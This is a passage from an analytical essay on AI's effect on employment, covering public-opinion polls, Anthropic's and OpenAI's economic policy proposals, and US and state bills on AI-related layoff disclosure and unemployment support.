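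| Will AI lead to faster economic growth? | CivicScience, over 7,300 adults online, October 1–26, 2026 (Berkowitz) | Positive answers ahead by 10 points |
| Will AI create more jobs? | The same CivicScience poll | Negative answers ahead by 30.4 points |
| Is AI good or bad for society? | Ipsos, 2,545 adults, October 9–13, 2026 (Roser) | Extremely bad 17%, extremely good 2% |

Pew surveyed Americans about a month after Altman's talk in Sydney, and only one in twenty expected AI to create jobs on balance. That doesn't prove his reassurance failed. The share expecting fewer jobs had risen to 71%, from 64% when Pew last asked in 2024, but it might have risen further if executives had gone on predicting disaster.

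The CivicScience results are more interesting, though an online poll deserves less weight than a random sample. People seem to believe the companies about growth but not about jobs. Those who expect AI to make the economy boom without creating jobs accept that the technology works, and their view is closer to Amodei's than to Altman's.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told CNBC in May that people fear for their jobs because smart people keep telling them to, according to ifeng. Forecasts of job loss may well have added to the fear, but they can't be the whole reason. Job loss was already among the main reasons for Americans' concern about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and in 2024, before Amodei's interview about entry-level work, nearly two thirds expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

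Some people think they have seen the effects themselves. Berkowitz cites an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. That result is compatible with a stable labor market. If each young adult knows 100 people and the losses are evenly spread, a quarter of them would know someone who had lost a job to AI even if only about three people in a thousand had. Respondents may also blame AI for layoffs that had another cause.

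Opinion of AI was more favorable in one October poll. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably between October 1 and 5, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. This could be the start of a recovery or a blip. Viewing AI favorably also doesn't mean expecting more jobs, since an accounting clerk can like ChatGPT and still think it will eliminate her job.

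### Distrust of the company or distrust of the goal

Polls about AI companies are more relevant here than polls about AI, because a person can dislike AI without distrusting the companies that make it. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most American voters doubt that the people who run AI companies will put society first. The article is an opinion piece, but the claim is consistent with the other polls. Americans don't have much faith in the government on AI either. Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to do a good job of handling it. Democrats have also become more skeptical than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February survey.

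The gap between the companies' promises and their goals could cause distrust in two ways. People may notice that executives contradict themselves, or they may understand the goal and object to it.

People who have followed Altman have some grounds for the first kind of distrust. In 2023 he complained to The Atlantic that many people working on AI "pretend that it's only going to be good" and that it will be only "a supplement" to people's work. In 2026 he himself promised tools that augment people. His views are more consistent than these two statements suggest, but few workers will read the decade of essays that shows this.

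There is better evidence for the second kind. Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, and eight in ten told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a high priority for the government. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People could give any of these answers without having caught anyone in a contradiction. Technology founders were more eager for AI to advance in a poll by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, which ifeng describes. About 77% of them thought the United States should speed up AI innovation as much as possible, compared with only about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats.

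Politics seems to explain a good part of the recent change in trust, and executives' statements about jobs have little to do with it. Democrats and Republicans hear the same executives, so if inconsistency were the main problem, it should bother both parties about equally. According to The Washington Times (2026), the two parties had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026, after an administration that promotes AI had taken office, Democrats had almost no favorable view of them. AP-NORC also found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans say AI is moving too quickly.

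None of these polls showed people a company's promise beside its goal and then measured their trust, so they don't directly test whether the inconsistency between the two affects trust. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning office workers to read Altman's reassurance from May 2026, OpenAI's definition of AGI, both texts or neither, and then asking how much they trust the company. If the definition alone lowered trust as much as both texts together, people would be objecting to the goal. If trust fell much further among those who read both, the inconsistency would also be lowering trust.

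OpenAI could reduce the first kind of distrust by explaining how its promise to workers fits with its Charter, and for how long. But this would do little to reassure an accountant who already understands that OpenAI is trying to build a machine that outperforms her, and it might make her trust the company less.

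## What the gap means for policy

Governments will prepare differently depending on whether they believe the augmentation message or the forecasts about AGI. If AI mostly makes workers more productive, an accounting clerk may need some training and help finding an employer who wants her new skills. If AI can do her work and most other work for less than she needs to live on, training won't be enough, and she will need income from something other than wages.

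Governments depend on wages too. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework points out that the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, so if income shifted from labor to capital, the government would collect a smaller share of national income just as more people needed support. Suppose wages are 60% of national income and are taxed at 30%, while all other income is taxed at 15%. The government collects 24% of national income. If wages fall to 30% of national income, it collects 19.5%, and the economy has to grow by about 23% before revenue recovers.

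Some preparations make sense either way, such as fixing the state unemployment systems that couldn't keep up with claims during the pandemic. Others help in one future but do harm in the other. A tax credit for firms that keep their clerks is useful if the clerks will soon have other work to do, but otherwise the government is paying firms to postpone layoffs. Anthropic warns that some remedies for a temporary shock could backfire in a lasting one, because they tie people's income more tightly to having a job.

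### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, is an attempt to plan for an uncertain future. It uses the unemployment rate to determine how much the government should do.

| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | An investment account for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies | Wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for keeping and redeploying workers, training grants, job matching |
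| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state | Help for hard-hit industries, payments to people who have run out of benefits or can't find a first job, rules on the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support that moves toward a common minimum | New taxes, possibly a universal basic income or public stakes in AI companies, more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

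With unemployment at 4.2% in June, the United States was already close to the first tier. Most of the measures in that tier assume that displaced workers will find other jobs. Wage insurance, for example, temporarily replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If it covered half the gap, a clerk who went from $60,000 a year to $44,000 would receive $8,000 a year.

Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for these measures is uneven. American evidence suggests that wage insurance can pay for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, though short programs tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Job recommendation systems have modest effects. These findings are awkward for AI companies that promise to augment workers, since training is the help they offer most often.

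The investment accounts are meant for the longer term, and Anthropic concedes that they won't cushion job losses that happen soon. It doesn't propose an amount, but a $5,000 account growing 7% a year would be worth about $9,800 after ten years, less than two months' pay for a clerk who earns $30 an hour.

If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would also support rules on how quickly firms displace workers, provided that the rules apply to everyone. It cites theory by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that slowing or redirecting a technology can leave society better off if the technology disrupts many lives and the government can't compensate the losers well. Anthropic doesn't specify the rules, but a legislature could, for instance, limit how many jobs a firm may automate in a year or charge a fee for each job automated.

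Such rules would come late. At 10% unemployment, more than twice as many people would be out of work as in June 2026, and a limit on further automation wouldn't give them their jobs back. A government would also need to know why unemployment had risen. It reached 10% in October 2009 because of a financial crisis, and slowing automation would have done little for people who lost their jobs then.

The unemployment rate can also understate the damage. If a town has 96 people with jobs and four looking for one, its unemployment rate is 4%. If eight clerks then lose their jobs to AI and all look for work, the rate rises to 12%. If they all retire early or give up looking instead, they no longer count as part of the labor force, and the rate rises only to 4.3%. Anthropic recognizes the problem and wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, the labor share and the number of people in the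 labor force as well, but it sets no thresholds for them.

It doesn't put a number on the third tier either. Official monthly unemployment peaked at 14.8% in April 2020, while economists estimate it was about 25% in 1933, so "historical peaks" could mean very different rates. Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario", but it lists candidates, including taxes on AI use, higher capital gains taxes and a universal basic income.

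### OpenAI in April and in June

OpenAI's policy paper of April 6, 2026, was bolder. The company's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists its proposals, 11 of which concern the economy. They include a national investment fund that gives every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, benefits that follow workers from job to job, and a formal say for workers in how employers use AI.

The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that OpenAI suggested higher capital gains taxes at the top and "taxes related to automated labor". OpenAI also wanted employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay, and to keep it if productivity held up. Cash assistance and training vouchers would start automatically when measures of disruption crossed preset thresholds, and stop when conditions stabilized. OpenAI didn't specify those thresholds, so on this point Anthropic's plan is more useful to a legislator.

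The investment fund would help the clerk only if it held a lot of money, and OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out the funding. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels recalls Altman's earlier suggestion that companies above a certain size contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. A company worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion a year, or a little under $100 for each American adult. Many large companies would have to contribute before the fund could replace anyone's wages.

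Gardels considered the paper more visionary than anything politicians had produced. Critics told Fortune that it was a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company risks little by publishing an ambitious idea that it never lobbies for, so what OpenAI asked governments to do next is a better test of its commitment.

OpenAI (2026) asked for much less in its public policy agenda of June 3. It supports training, AI literacy, regional hubs that connect employers with colleges and unions, help for small businesses that want to adopt AI, and transparency about AI's effects on the workforce. It also promises to work with policymakers on a more ambitious agenda that "contemplates portable benefits, tax modernization, public wealth funds, and adaptive safety nets". The document doesn't mention the shorter week or the formal say for workers. OpenAI endorses three state measures on frontier safety by name,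 but none on work.

When OpenAI published the April paper, it wrote that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Most of what it firmly supported two months later was incremental. It did offer people developing the larger ideas research grants of up to $100,000 and credits for using its models, and it received more than 400 responses.

### Which future the proposals fit

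The April paper fits OpenAI's goal of building general intelligence much better than its augmentation message. If AI only makes workers more productive, governments have less reason to replace taxes on wages or send every citizen a dividend. The June agenda fits the augmentation message, because training is useful only while employers still want to employ people. OpenAI promised everyone on Earth a personal AGI five days after publishing that agenda.

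Anthropic's recommendations have a similar problem. The company calibrated them to AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year, although Amodei has predicted that AI may be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Its most definite proposals therefore cover the period when the claim that AI will augment workers is most plausible. Anthropic lists options for the world it says its technology may create, and promises that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share".

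Both companies have a decent defense for leaving the expensive measures vague. Nobody has run an economy in which most income comes from sources other than work, so a detailed tax plan for one would be mostly guesswork, and training bills are much easier to pass. But the companies are growing richer and more powerful in the meantime, and a government that waits for a crisis may find it harder to tax them. Congress could reduce this risk by passing a tax on AI revenue now, to take effect only if labor's share of income falls below a set level. A company that sincerely expects either to augment workers or to pay its share should have little objection, since in the first case it would never owe the tax.

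### Bills, laws and layoff notices

American legislators seem to be planning mostly for augmentation so far. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many recent bills in Congress would create training programs, while others would collect data or extend benefits. The table gives the latest reported status of the main measures.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
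|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Make major companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on their staffing every quarter | In the Senate since November 2025 and the House since June 2026, not law |
| Workforce Transparency Act (federal) | Let AI developers and their business customers volunteer usage data | Introduced in April 2026 and referred to committee |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (federal) | Pay up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefits once the jobless rate reaches 8.5% | Introduced in October 2026 |
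| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal) | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Introduced in September 2026, not law |
| New York layoff notices | Ask employers whether layoffs are related to AI | In force since 2025 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Require annual reports from firms with more than 50 employees | Passed both houses in June 2026, unsigned in late August |
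| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Require layoff notices to cover any connection with AI | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Require layoff notices to identify jobs lost to AI | Signed in September 2026, in force from July 2027 |

The benefits bill would apply once unemployment reached 8.5%, earlier than Anthropic's proposed threshold of about 10%. The current standard is up to 26 weeks of benefits (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Like most measures in Anthropic's second tier, the bill would help a clerk who finds work after nine months more than one whose occupation has disappeared.

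New York's experience is discouraging for anyone hoping that a form will get employers to report AI job cuts truthfully. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that no employer filed a notice citing AI in the year after the state added the question. Over roughly the same period, employers across the country openly blamed AI for job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts it recorded. New York has about 6% of the country's population, so its proportionate share would be around 8,500.

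Many of those cuts may have been too small to need a notice. Employers also have a reason to tell investors that AI has let them cut staff, because it makes them sound efficient, and a reason not to tick the box on a state form, because it may attract questions from regulators and unions. Both numbers are therefore unreliable, and the count from company statements is probably too high while the count from state forms is probably too low.

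California's law covers layoffs that AI "wholly or substantially" causes, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An earlier version required 90 days' notice when AI eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer, Ogletree explains. The final law keeps the state's existing 60-day notice period and thresholds, which generally start at 50 layoffs, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. An accounting firm that replaces 30 clerks with AI therefore won't have to tell them so, as the earlier version would have required. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and penalties.

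The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the only measure in the table aimed at what the companies are trying to build. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. These traits matter more for office jobs than the ban on superintelligence itself, because an AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to do a company's accounts. If they cover today's models, as the headline suggests, the law would protect clerks from replacement but also take away tools that help them. Because the same models serve both purposes, a legislature can't easily ban the pursuit of AGI and keep the products that augment workers.

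Since 2021, Germany's Works Constitution Act has explicitly required employers to inform and consult an elected works council when they plan to use AI in work processes. The council can bring in an expert to help it assess the system. This gives employees a chance to ask whether the company wants to augment or replace them before it decides, whereas an American layoff notice comes after the decision. But works councils generally can't veto a decision to automate, and many small firms don't have one.

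### How much disclosure would reveal

Disclosure rules could show whether companies' promises match their plans, depending on what companies must report. The Clarity Act would require some of the right information. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) explains that employers would report layoffs caused by AI, people hired because of it, people retrained, and vacancies left unfilled for reasons substantially related to AI. The last category is especially valuable because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground mainly through reduced hiring.

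An employer could still comply without revealing much. Meta told its staff that the May layoffs were about the cost of computing, so under this bill it might have reported that AI replaced none of the roughly 8,000 people it laid off. A firm that never advertises a job has no vacancy to report. Payroll figures linked to spending on AI would be harder to manipulate, since neither depends on a manager's explanation. They wouldn't prove that AI eliminated a job, but researchers could use them to compare thousands of similar firms.

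The Workforce Transparency Act requires much less of AI developers. *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. The bill's text, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), suggests why they support it. Participation is voluntary, and federal agencies may not hold it against a company that declines. The published data can't identify which company supplied it, and the submissions are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A developer can also withhold information by defining it as confidential in its contracts.

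Even a company that cooperated fully would report only what share of AI use goes to broad activities such as writing and coding, broken down by place, age and time. That wouldn't show whether Claude helped an accountant or did her work without her. Anthropic already publishes more than this in its Economic Index. In June it also called for mandatory reporting by AI developers, including itself, which goes well beyond the voluntary reporting bill it supported in April.

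One part of that bill could be quite useful, though. It orders the Labor Department to set up a working group on combining employment data by age and occupation, whether or not any AI company takes part. Better public data would help economists see whether young accountants are losing ground, so they wouldn't have to rely on data from a private payroll company.

Internal forecasts would reveal more about a company's sincerity than usage data. If OpenAI tells the public that AI will augment accountants but expects its accounting customers to halve their staff, legislators should know. None of the bills in the table would require companies to publish such forecasts. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on a separate Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Congress could use the same mechanism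 for internal forecasts.

A company could get around a general duty to publish forecasts by not writing any down, or by publishing one so broad that it fits every outcome. The government should instead ask companies the same specific questions each year. For example, it could ask how much of a company's revenue in three years will, by the company's own estimate, come from money that customers now spend on wages. Executives might still answer cautiously, but anyone could compare their answers with later results and with what the company had told investors. Meta's plan to replace staff with agents became public only because Reuters obtained internal documents, and a government can't rely on journalists to obtain such documents every time.

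Independent economists could test whether AI caused the changes in employment, as long as they choose their own questions and can publish results that AI companies dislike. The departures from OpenAI's economics team show why that matters. Grants alone don't provide this independence, since an economist with $1 million in credits can run OpenAI's models without learning which employers use them to replace people. A company can also look open by funding productivity studies while refusing to share the data needed to study layoffs. Anthropic's proposal for a small government unit that tracks AI's effects would help, especially if Congress gave the unit the power to demand data.

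Liability for statements to investors has more force, but it protects investors rather than workers. An investor loses money if AI replaces *fewer* workers than a company promised, so the threat of a lawsuit mainly discourages companies from exaggerating how much AI will automate. A student who trained as an accountant because an executive told her AI would augment accountants has no claim as a shareholder. Companies can also protect themselves by listing every possible outcome as a risk or by saying less, so heavier liability could make Amodei quieter about AI's dangers without changing what Anthropic builds.

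Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the harm a company's products could do to everyone else. It would describe, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations such as Anthropic to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than the results, and the new statement could easily have the same flaw. It would be more useful if it had to include figures, such as the change in headcount at Anthropic's largest customers.

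### Whether governments can steer AI toward helping workers

Apart from the ban and the rules on how fast AI displaces workers, these measures either respond to AI's effects or reveal them. Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors want governments to influence the kind of AI that companies build. They argue that policy can push developers toward products that make workers' expertise more valuable, such as the assistant they imagine for trained aircraft mechanics.

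Noah Smith doubts that this is feasible, writing in Noahpinion that society "simply can't mandate the economic value of a technology before it exists". Good evidence supports his view. A regulator who saw the first navigation app couldn't easily have predicted how many drivers it would help and how many it would hurt. General-purpose models make such predictions even harder, because the same model can train an accountant or replace her.

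But a government doesn't need to predict a technology's value to change the incentives for using it. Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 a year and her employer also pays 7.65% in payroll tax, so she costs $64,590 before benefits. An AI system that does her work for $62,000 would save the firm money, although it costs more than her wages. If Congress swapped the payroll tax for one that was the same whether a person or a machine did the work, the firm would have no reason to replace her at that price. The taxes on automated labor that OpenAI has suggested work on the same principle.

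Smith's objection is therefore much stronger against telling laboratories what to invent than against changing what employers pay for. It is also narrower than it sounds, since Smith himself hopes researchers will choose to build more AI that augments people. Amodei's account of how companies find and fix their models' weaknesses supports the idea that developers have a choice. Governments could influence that choice through research grants and purchases, without banning anything.

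But tax incentives will probably work only for a limited time. If the cost of the AI falls from $62,000 to $5,000, removing the payroll tax will no longer save the clerk's job, and an automation tax large enough to save it would make bookkeeping cost about twelve times as much as necessary. Voters seem very unlikely to accept that extra cost for bank reconciliations, though some might accept it for nurses or teachers, whose work they value partly because a person does it.
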